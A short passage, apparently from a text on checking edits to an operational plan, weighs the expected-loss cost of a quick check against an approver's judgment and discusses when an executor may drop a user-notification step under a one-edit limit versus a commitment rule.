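The quick check raises the expected loss from €500 to €4,000. The approver should accept the quick check only if the hour it saves is worth more than €3,500. The one-edit limit would allow this replacement without anyone making that comparison.

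**No notice to users.** The first four steps are unchanged, so only the end of the plan needs rechecking. Without the notice, the users don't know about the move, which breaks the third property. A commitment rule would also forbid this edit if the company had promised the notice, but the one-edit limit would allow it. If another team has already told everyone, the executor can add that fact to the model once someone confirms it. The third property then holds without the notice, so the executor can leave the step out.
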